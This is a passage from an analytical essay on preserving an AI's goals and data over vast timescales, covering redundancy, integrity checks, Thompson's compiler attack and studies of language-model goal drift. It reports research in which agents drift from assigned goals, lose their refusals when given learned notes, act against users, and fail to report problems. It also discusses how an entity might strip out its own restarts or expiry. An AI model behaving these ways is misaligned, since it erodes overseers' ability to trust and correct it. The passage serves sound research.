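The usual precaution is to update one site at a time and wait before updating the next. Suppose the institution issues one update a year, and one in 1,000 contains a fault that would destroy the data. That makes a billion such faults in a trillion years. To stay within the 1% budget, the chance that a fault remains hidden until every site has installed it must be below 1 in 100 billion. A month's wait between sites is long enough to reveal a fault that crashes machines on the first day, but a fault like the one in the drives would require a wait of more than three years and nine months.

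Copies around different stars could use the same precaution. A faulty update and the warning about it travel at the same speed, so a warning sent a year after the update arrives a year after it. If each site stored new software for a century before installing it, most warnings would arrive in time, at least from nearby stars. The delay would also hold up urgent repairs.

The institution could instead stop updating the software. The limit of 3 in 10¹⁴ assumes that shared events occur at a constant rate forever, but a finite number of updates can introduce only a finite number of new flaws. If the software stayed the same after the first thousand updates, the hazard rate might fall as years passed without trouble, and the total risk could stay small over a trillion years. This seems the most promising reply to the common-cause calculation. However, the software would have to keep working on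 replacement hardware from factories that change over time, flaws that depend on the date would remain, and the institution could not fix a weakness that an enemy discovered.

### What diversity can achieve

An institution could use several designs to make it less likely that one flaw affects every site. In software, this method is called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. Computer scientists proposed it in 1978, hoping that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

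Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

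Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one program from the University of California, Irvine failed on all of them too. By chance, those two would be expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment.

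About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who never speak to each other make mistakes in the same places. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

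Supporters of the method criticized the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately, and that the study examined only whether the versions failed independently. They had never claimed that the method was useless, and their data show that it isn't. Their counts imply that, averaged over every possible group of three programs, at least two of the three were wrong on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 702 for a single program. A vote among three would therefore have removed about 95% of the failures, whereas it would have removed 99.8% if the programs had failed independently.

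Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But versions written by the same model may share mistakes, much as the students' versions did.

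The institution can also diversify its hardware, locations and management. Suppose it divides its sites into families, each with its own chips, software and managers, so that a shared event destroys only one family. If *b* is 1%, each family is lost about once in 270 years. If the others can restore it within a day and the families fail independently, the chance of losing four families at once within a trillion years is about 4 in a million. The number of families needed again grows only logarithmically with the time span, because each new family makes a simultaneous loss 100,000 times less likely.

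However, the families must be independent, just as the sites had to be. If a fraction *c* of the events that destroy one family destroy them all, *b* × *c* must stay below 3 in 10¹⁴. With *b* at 1%, *c* must be below about 3 in 10¹². The students' programs shared a far larger fraction of their failures than that. If each layer of diversity removed 95% of the remaining shared failures, as a vote among three of those programs would have, the institution would need about nine layers, but location, hardware, software and management provide only four.

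Testing can't establish that *c* or *b* is small enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures, even at the reliability that life-critical systems require. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The problem is worse for the archive, because an operator would have to record about 10¹⁴ site failures without one shared event to be 95% confident that *b* is below 3 in 10¹⁴. With six sites, that would take about 50 trillion years.

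### Getting diverse systems to agree

Copies that are built differently still need a way to check whether they hold the same goals. Knight and Leveson knew of an earlier experiment in which programs seemed to have failed because they did the same arithmetic in different orders and rounding made their results slightly different. To avoid this, they gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers. That function contributed to a fault shared by four of the programs. Their programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and its limited precision made some of the answers wrong in borderline cases.

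On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar pair of programs near Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Both systems could stop safely. An archive can also stop rewriting its copies while someone investigates, but the copies keep decaying in the meantime.

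AI systems are harder to compare while they are running. Two working chips of different makes may round numbers differently, and over a long calculation a tiny difference can grow until the two systems choose different actions. An exact vote would then count a working machine as faulty. Allowing small differences would avoid that, but it would also let small corruptions through. Exact comparison would work if every chip did its arithmetic identically, but any flaw in that method would then affect all of them.

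Stored data are the easier case, because every site can keep the same bits on different equipment and compare the copies exactly. The sites need to agree only on the order of the bits, how to compute a checksum, and how to decide which copy is right. An institution could write these rules down in a few pages and check them far more thoroughly than a whole operating system. But all the sites would still share the same rules, and anyone with the authority to change them could change what every site accepts as correct.

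## Checking whether the repair process can be trusted

Somebody or something has to carry out the rules that decide which copy is right. A repair process is honest if it does what its stated rule requires, such as "rewrite any copy that differs from the majority". A faulty voting circuit breaks the rule by accident, but someone who breaks it on purpose can choose which bits to change, where and when, and can change every copy at once. The failure rates calculated so far therefore don't apply to deliberate tampering.

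### What a code guarantees against deliberate changes

The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, and a code's minimum distance *d* is the smallest distance between any two valid strings. If at most (*d* − 1)/2 symbols are wrong, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so a decoder can restore it. This holds even if an adversary chooses the errors, whereas Shannon's theorem covers only random noise.

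The numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9, which lie on a straight line, illustrate the guarantee and its limit. Two different lines share at most one point, so *d* is 3 and the code can correct one wrong number. If an attacker changes the 7 to an 8, the other three numbers still lie on the original line and the decoder restores the 7. If the attacker instead changes the 5 to a 6 and the 7 to a 9, the stored numbers become 3, 6, 9 and 9, and the first three lie on a new line. The decoder then treats the last 9 as the error and changes it to 12, so all four numbers now lie on the attacker's line.

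The sixteen-site code has a minimum distance of 7, so it can survive the loss of six sites when the missing pieces are identified. It can correct only three wrong pieces if their locations are unknown, so four dishonest sites working together could make the decoder return false data. The BCH code inside each site had about a 5 in 10¹² chance of failing from random flips in a trillion years, but an attacker can defeat it immediately by changing five well-chosen bits in one block.

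These limits don't constrain a repair process that can write to every copy. It can replace all the copies with a different valid string, which will pass every check the code provides. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the process can write to those too.

### What could go wrong in one repair cycle

A repair cycle has five steps, and tampering is possible at each:

| Step | Honest repair | What a dishonest part could do |
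|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch the data from every site | Give false contents for one or more copies |
| Compare | Find the copies that differ | Ignore a difference or invent one |
| Judge | Apply the rule to choose the reference copy | Apply another rule, or treat good copies as missing |
| Rewrite | Replace the bad copies with the reference copy | Write something else |
| Log | Record what happened | Leave out or falsify an entry |

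A false reading from one site does little harm, since the code treats it as one more wrong symbol. Errors in judging or rewriting are more dangerous because they can affect every site. A false log doesn't damage the data, but it can hide damage from the people or machines that would otherwise investigate.

An institution can assign these steps to different machines, so the one that chooses the reference copy can't write to storage. The machines that write to storage would then need their own way to verify that data is genuine.

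### How long integrity checks last

A simple checksum can't protect against deliberate changes. If the checksum is the sum of the stored numbers, then 3, 5, 7 and 9 give 24, but so do 4, 4, 7 and 9. Better checksums use more complicated formulas, but anyone who knows the formula can work out a change that leaves the result the same, or just store a new checksum with the new data. A competent engineer could do this even with the 163-bit checksum that would catch random errors in 10⁴⁷ copyings.

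A cryptographic hash is also a short string computed from the data, but it is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. A digital signature adds a secret key. Only the key's owner can sign the data, but anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If every piece in the sixteen-site code carried a signature, the institution could discard any piece that failed the check. The code would then have to handle missing pieces rather than wrong ones, so it could survive six dishonest sites instead of three.

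Hashes and signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The hash function MD5 appeared in 1992, and by 2004 researchers could produce two inputs with the same hash. Its successor, SHA-1, appeared in 1995 and was broken the same way in 2017. Public-key signatures date from the 1970s, so even the oldest have faced only about fifty years of attack, and a trillion years is twenty billion times as long.

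HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, did much worse. It was a candidate for a US standard when the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the algorithm, not in anyone's code. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack halved HAWK's key strength. It took 60 hours and about $100,000, and years of expert review had missed the flaw. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make the attack about 18 billion billion times easier. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that a 96-core server recovered a key for HAWK-256, a challenge version, in under four hours. No production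 system used HAWK, and the attack does not extend to the other candidate signature schemes.

In a joint statement that December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but they do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. In an archive, a flaw like this would be a common-cause failure. It would be present at every site from the first day, so comparing copies would never reveal it. The two companies reported their findings to the US government, but an attacker who found such a flaw first would have good reason to keep it secret.

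The institution could replace each signature scheme before anyone breaks it, by checking the data with the old scheme and then signing it with a new one. Doing this every 30 years would mean 33 billion replacements over a trillion years. To stay within the 1% failure budget, the chance that an attacker secretly breaks the old scheme before its replacement would have to be below 3 in 10¹³ each time. Cryptographers may eventually develop a scheme that will never be broken, but the institution couldn't be sure of that without a proof.

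### Checks that need a secret but no hard problem

Some checks work no matter how much computing power the attacker has. One such check uses a prime number *p* and two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1. The tag for a message *m* is the remainder when *am* + *b* is divided by *p*. With *p* = 101, *a* = 17 and *b* = 5, the message 3 has the tag 56.

Suppose an attacker sees this message and its tag, and wants to replace the 3 with a 4. The correct tag would be 73, but the attacker doesn't know *a* or *b*. Exactly 101 pairs of secret numbers fit what the attacker has seen, and each gives a different tag for 4. Any guess therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of being right, and a faster computer doesn't improve those odds. Cryptographers call such a check information-theoretic, because the attacker lacks information rather than computing time.

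For a large file, the institution divides the data into *n* blocks and computes

*t* = *b* + *am*₁ + *a*²*m*₂ + … + *a*^*n* *m*ₙ,

again keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. A false file with a guessed tag passes for at most *n* of the *p* possible values of *a*. A petabyte contains about 6 × 10¹³ blocks of 128 bits. If *p* is just above 2¹²⁸, a forgery has at most about a 2 in 10²⁵ chance of passing. An attacker who tried once a day for a trillion years would have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of ever succeeding.

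The key is hard to keep secret. Anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both require *a* and *b*, so the institution can't give the key to the machine it wants to guard against. It could split the key among sixteen sites, using the same kind of curve as the sixteen-site code, so that any ten shares would reconstruct the key but nine shares would reveal nothing. But a thief who copied one share per century would have the key after a thousand years. The sites would have to keep replacing their shares with new ones for the same key and erasing the old ones, because a few forgotten backups of old shares could give the key away.

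### Thompson's compiler

Every check needs a program to carry it out, and someone may have tampered with that program. A second program could inspect the first, but then something would have to inspect the second.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the best-known example. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the binary code that a machine runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source code once, he could delete both alterations from it, and the binary would still add them to each new compiler.

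Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this trick on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that it would be even harder to find in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor.

An institution that keeps rebuilding its repair software for new hardware is vulnerable to the same attack. The attacker has to succeed only once, because the institution would then keep copying the altered program along with everything else, and an audit of the source code would find nothing.

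Wheeler's method for detecting the attack uses a second compiler from a different source. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source code, and *T* is the second compiler. The test has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with *T* to produce a new compiler, *B*. Its bits will usually differ from *A*'s because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
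2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to produce *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* really came from *s*, then *A* and *B* are two translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input, so *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains hidden code that isn't in *s*, *C* will lack it and the comparison will fail. *T* can be slow, and can even be malicious as long as its tampering doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection.

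Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler gives the same output every time. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to check the source code for malicious instructions. An institution that had standardized on a single compiler would have no *T* to test it with.

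### Mutual checking

Earlier defences against Thompson's attack required users to recompile their own compilers, which is often impractical. A central trusted agent could do this for everyone, but Wheeler objects that this "simply moves the best point of attack". A central repair service has the same weakness. Instead, each site can control its own storage, compare its data with the others' and rewrite only its own copy. A dishonest site can then corrupt its own data and send false messages, but it can't overwrite another site's data.

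A dishonest site can send different values to different sites. Suppose sites 1, 2 and 3 are trying to agree on a bit. Site 1 sends site 2 a 1, but site 3 reports to site 2 that site 1 sent it a 0. Site 2 can't determine which of them is dishonest. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that, without signatures, honest sites can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of all sites are dishonest. Tolerating ten dishonest sites therefore takes at least 31 sites in total.

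Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given site, independently of the others, and the institution restores every site to a trustworthy state at the end of each year. The attacker needs to take over eleven of the 31 sites in the same year. The chance of that is about 7 in 10¹⁵, just within the yearly limit of 1 in 10¹⁴.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If nobody restores compromised sites, the attacker can take them over one at a time and will control eleven after about 43 years on average. Attacks are also less likely than accidents to be independent, because someone who has found a way into one site will try it on the rest, and it will probably work wherever the software is the same.

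### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can let a site accept a program without trusting its author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI systems are well suited to writing such proofs because a proof checker will reject any that are invalid. The checker is itself a small, verified program, so an institution could concentrate its auditing there, write several versions of the checker and run them on different machines. This doesn't remove the need to trust some code, but it greatly reduces the amount.

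Cost used to be the main obstacle to formally verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs were about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but the proof-checking program Rocq could check it.

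Verifying compiled code partly answers Thompson, because his hidden alterations were in the binary and a proof about the binary has to take them into account. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, similarly says that proofs about binaries for x86 processors, which many computers use, don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

But Claude proved only that the tested programs will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Thompson's altered login program could meet that standard, since it can accept an extra password without crashing. So could a repair program that replaced every copy of an AI's goals. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked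 proof verifies only its own model and specification.

The correct specification for a voting program is fairly short. The program must write the majority value of each bit and change nothing else. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that software close to the machine, like a database, is easier to specify than software close to the user. Repairing stored bits is close to the machine, so it is much easier to specify than deciding whether an AI has interpreted its goals correctly.

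The model of the computer can also be wrong. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified version of a RISC-V chip. They don't cover abnormal hardware behavior, so they offer no protection against the processors that silently miscalculate. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar gap in software. An AI agent ran 105 million tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in the programming language Lean. It found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The error affected every version of Lean up to that time. If an institution had relied on Lean for its repair program, every site would have had the same flaw.

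### AI agents as maintainers

Some maintenance can't be described in a short specification. It includes diagnosing unfamiliar faults, choosing a new signature scheme when the old one looks weak, and deciding whether a strange warning is real. In the scenario of *AGI and Lock-in*, AI agents would do this work. Finnveden and colleagues assume that aligned agents would never sabotage the institution, so the institution has to find out whether its agents are aligned.

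Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing the AIs in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to provoke bad behavior, and developing tools to read their thoughts. For important decisions, the institution could start several reset copies of the original AI and brief them differently. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. This reduces the influence of whoever controls the briefing, a weakness in MacAskill's version of the argument. Using several copies helps less if they all share the same flaw.

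An agent's expectations could also affect how hard it looks for faults. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer removed the theorems and documentation before the test, in case the AI agent gave up early because it knew the code came with proofs. An agent might also fail to report a problem, such as a missing file that kept it from finishing a repair.

Rare failures to report lost sites would matter over a trillion years, even if the maintainers intended no harm. Suppose the maintainers of six full copies fail to report 1% of lost sites, and nobody discovers those losses until an annual inspection. At Finnveden's rate of site failure, the chance of losing all the data within a trillion years rises from 0.04% to about 40%.

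The institution can rely less on maintainers' reports by testing the data directly. An auditor could send each site a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number combined with the stored data. A site that had lost its data couldn't answer correctly unless it got a copy from another site in time. The auditor would need a good copy of the data to check the answers, and a hash function that nobody had broken.

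### Weakening error correction on purpose

Formation Research worries that the preserved goals might be the wrong ones, and proposes ways to make a digital entity less stable so that a bad lock-in can end. One is to add random noise to an AI's weights while it runs. Another is to build in regular restarts, during which the entity would have to give up control. A third is to design the entity to deteriorate or stop working after a certain time.

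Formation Research concedes that adding errors would probably make the entity less capable in most cases, and that this may be unacceptable where people need reliability. Ideally, the errors would make an AI dictator bad at controlling people without making an AI driver bad at controlling a car, but nobody has shown how to target them so precisely. Random changes could also produce goals that are no better than the old ones.

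Reducing the number of copies would be a crude way to limit an entity's lifetime, and less predictable than a fixed expiry date. An error would get past daily repair about once every 500 years with three copies of a petabyte, and about once every 10 trillion years with five. A single wrong bit might also have no noticeable effect.

A restart meant to end a lock-in might make it last longer if it restores the entity's original goals, because this prevents goal drift. The restart would help end the lock-in only if other people or systems could intervene while the entity was not in control of its domain.

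Formation Research intends these measures for AI systems of roughly human ability and says they fail if the entity can modify its own architecture. An entity that wanted to preserve its goals could then remove the noise, the restarts or the expiry date, just as it would repair any other fault. To prevent that, someone else would need lasting control over its repair process, and anyone who took over that control could use it to change the goals.

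## Measuring errors in behaviour instead of bits

An honest repair process could keep every stored bit correct for a trillion years, and the AI might still end up pursuing something else. Let *E* be the event that an error changes the stored bits and survives correction. The probability that the AI's goals change is then

P(change) = P(*E*) × P(change given *E*) + P(no *E*) × P(change given no *E*).

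Nearly all the calculations so far have been about P(*E*). Codes, extra copies and distant sites shrink only the first product. With seven copies of each bit, random flips have about a 5 in 10¹² chance of corrupting a petabyte within a trillion years. But if the AI had a one in a billion chance per year of changing its goals while all its bits were correct, it would almost certainly change them in that time, and going from seven copies to nine would make no difference.

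The second product also covers an AI that changes its own stored weights by learning, because those changes are not errors.

### What flipped bits do to a language model

Engineers study faults by causing them deliberately, a method called fault injection. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three open language models, with 4 to 9 billion weights each, while the models took 13 standard tests. Most flips had little effect. Averaged over the three models, a random flip in a stored weight lowered the score on a science quiz from 76.3% to 74.9% at most, and on a programming test from 42.4% to 37.4%.

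Most of the damage came from flips in the top exponent bit. The models stored each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a number by less than 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 1,300, multiplying it by 65,536. On a set of yes-or-no questions, random flips in one model's intermediate results cut its accuracy from 84.0% to 82.7%, while flips in the top exponent bit alone cut it to 62.8%. One random flip in sixteen hits that bit, which is enough to explain nearly all of the 1.3-point loss from random flips.

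Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into a GPU's instructions while it ran six smaller models. The share of runs that failed rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, but crashes made up a growing part of these failures. Crashes are less worrying than silent errors because an institution can restart the program. Flips in the low-order bits caused silent errors in under 1% of runs, whereas flips in the top exponent bit caused them in about 24% of runs for two of the three model families.

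Much heavier damage can also have little effect. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each bit of the main weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flipped bits per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined it. In some of those 26, flipping just one of the same bits was enough to reproduce the collapse.

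Some individual weights strongly affect a model's behaviour. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero a few weights that earlier researchers had singled out. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to 42,000. The size of the damage depends on the test, since the same model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect.

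Training on faulty chips gives a similar result. Ma and colleagues trained models on such chips, and the models' weights drifted. But after fine-tuning, their answers differed from those of a model trained on working chips by no more than a different shuffle of the training data would cause. Counting wrong bits would have made the models look very different.

These experiments measured accuracy, prediction or whether the output changed at all, not goals. Random damage seems more likely to make a model incompetent than to give it a new and coherent aim. Faults sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, which comes closer to a change in what a model does. In the formula, an institution can assume that any surviving error changes the goals. That overstates the first product, but codes can make P(*E*) so small that the overstatement is harmless.

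### How correct bits can give different answers

The result of running stored weights depends partly on how the computer does its arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1.

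In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so nothing was random by design. One model's score on a mathematics competition still varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both kinds of variation disappeared on that test when the model used 32-bit arithmetic.

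Rounding has such large effects because the most likely next words are often nearly tied. In one case, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%, while another gave both about 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead. Each later word depends on the words already chosen, so after a different first choice the two answers become more and more different.

Other people's requests can also change a model's answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore get different answers at quiet and busy times. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested a compressed version of GPT-2 that scaled its numbers to fit the whole batch. Changing only the other texts in the batch changed 2.1% of its classifications in batches of 8, and 3.6%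 in batches of 256. Another model, BERT, was hardly affected.

These differences sometimes affect behaviour that people would call values. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that it did in 0.51% of cases, but a manual review found that most of these were rephrased refusals, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatic rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. In a retest of 55 suspect cases, the standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, while software that gives each request the same arithmetic in any batch produced none.

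Such software slows the main calculations by about 20% and works only within one type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). An institution that keeps replacing its hardware for a trillion years would have to either specify the arithmetic exactly and make every later chip follow it, or accept that nearly tied decisions will sometimes come out differently. The second option may be tolerable, because rounding doesn't alter the stored weights, so one odd decision need not make the next one worse.

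### Drift through memory and long tasks

An agent's notes and records last longer than a rounding error. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of real software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when given its notes, although its weights were the same.

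In a second test, seven leading models received records of earlier conversations and the feedback that followed. The models tended to repeat whatever had earned good feedback. A customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Several of the best models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the records.

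In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models keep their goals. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Emails and news stories then pushed for the opposite goal but never ordered a change. The drift score, from 0 for no drift to 1 for the maximum, compared the share of the budget that went to stocks that fit the assigned goal with the share in a run without pressure. Given a plain instruction to maximize profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A blunter instruction to pursue only that goal nearly eliminated the drift.

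In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift vanished, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behavior.

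In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to its goal for all 30 rounds despite the emails and news. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, and showed them its record. Several continued in the wrong direction. Others stated the right goal but failed to pursue it fully, for example by putting new money into the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments.

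This matters for an institution whose AI systems take over from one another. A new system could start from perfectly preserved weights and still pick up its predecessor's mistakes from the files it must read to do its job.

### What today's models can show about later ones

The fault-injection studies used small models, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The newest models in the drift studies are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. It would be a mistake to project these rates onto a system built to last a trillion years. The trading experiments suggest that susceptibility can fall quickly, since the newer models ignored pressure that had swayed the older ones. They also suggest that fixing one weakness may leave another, because some of the same models then followed a bad record.

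Arike and colleagues gave their agents goals in a prompt, and they warn that the findings may not carry over to goals that a model acquires in training. Agents may also drift less from some prompted goals than from others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that drift depends on how well an instruction fits the model's own values, as well as on outside pressure and accumulated context.

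Tests that find no goal drift are weak evidence that an AI's goals will stay unchanged for a trillion years. If an agent shows no drift in 240 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% per run, at 95% confidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testing practice has no general criterion for goal drift, and that the proposed criteria are early and not standardized.

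The experiments show that the behaviour of some working AI systems can change even when their bits are correct. They also identify channels through which this happens, such as memory and inherited records, that any later system would have to close. They cannot give the value of P(change given no *E*) for a machine that nobody has built.

### Goals in a file and goals spread through a system

Finnveden has argued that if an AI's goals were in a file that learning never changed, storing that file with enough redundancy would nearly solve the problem of goal stability. Most precautions against drift would then be unnecessary.

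The file would still have to mean the same thing to the system that reads it. An AI built in 1780 might have been given the goal of increasing the world's supply of caloric, the fluid that many chemists then thought heat was. If it later learned that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric doesn't exist, every letter of "caloric" in its goal would be intact, but it would have to decide whether it wanted more heat, higher temperatures or nothing at all. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and a goal defined in terms of the old model is no longer well defined in the new one. He argued that such agents need a definite procedure for carrying their goals across.

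An institution could also store that procedure and protect it as carefully as the goal. But someone has to write the procedure before knowing what the AI will discover. Goals such as "protect human beings" could face the same difficulty even without a revolution in physics, if people begin to copy their minds or merge them with machines.

Goals are harder to preserve when they are spread through an AI's habits of thought, which is the case Finnveden and colleagues consider for most of their discussion of drift. Learning a new skill might then change what the AI wants. Shao and colleagues found evidence for this in current models. They tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems of their own making, without anyone adding harmful examples. The models' safety scores fell after the training, and the decline was gradual in the two models tracked over 200 steps.

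However, Kadadekar cites research showing that a compact pattern inside a model can control whether it refuses requests, and that small changes to the weights can damage its safety while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. So at least one value-like behavior has a fairly definite location. But the pattern is not as separate from the rest of the model as a file would be, because ordinary training can overwrite it.

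### The objection that codes cannot cover learning

Remmelt Ellen raised a more general objection in an online exchange with Shulman about self-replicating space probes. A probe that can start a civilization around another star must write new code for itself and act on an environment nobody has described in advance. Ellen argued that comparison with stored copies cannot detect and correct the errors that arise from this interaction.

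Shulman replied that this overstated the role of error-correcting codes in his argument. The codes keep the original programs available for eons so that those programs, with various amounts of learning of their own, can evaluate later changes. The codes do not cover every change that could come from learning, although he thought the results of learning could be stable for other reasons.

Ellen then brought in Forrest Landry, who took the objection further. Landry argued that any method of keeping an AI aligned must work like error correction, by detecting the AI's effects, comparing them with some internal reference, and correcting the difference. He therefore thought the limits of error correction also limit alignment. He also doubted that a small stored directive could govern a huge optimizing system. Shulman had suggested in 2012 that the directives might add only one part in a billion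 to a probe's data. Landry compared such a directive to one person trying to direct 100,000 people shouting at each other in an auditorium.

Shulman concedes in his reply that codes apply only to the first product in the formula, which is the most important point for the storage calculation. But Landry's conclusion is too strong, because he uses "error correction" for both codes and feedback, which have different limits. A thermostat can keep a room near 20 °C without detecting every draught, because it only has to measure the temperature and respond. It is also tiny compared with the building it controls, so small size alone doesn't prevent a controller from working. But a thermostat works because temperature is easy to measure. The restored originals in Shulman's reply would have to measure goals and, as with MacAskill's reloaded AGI, their measurements could depend on information from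 the rest of the system.

### Testing the remedies for drift

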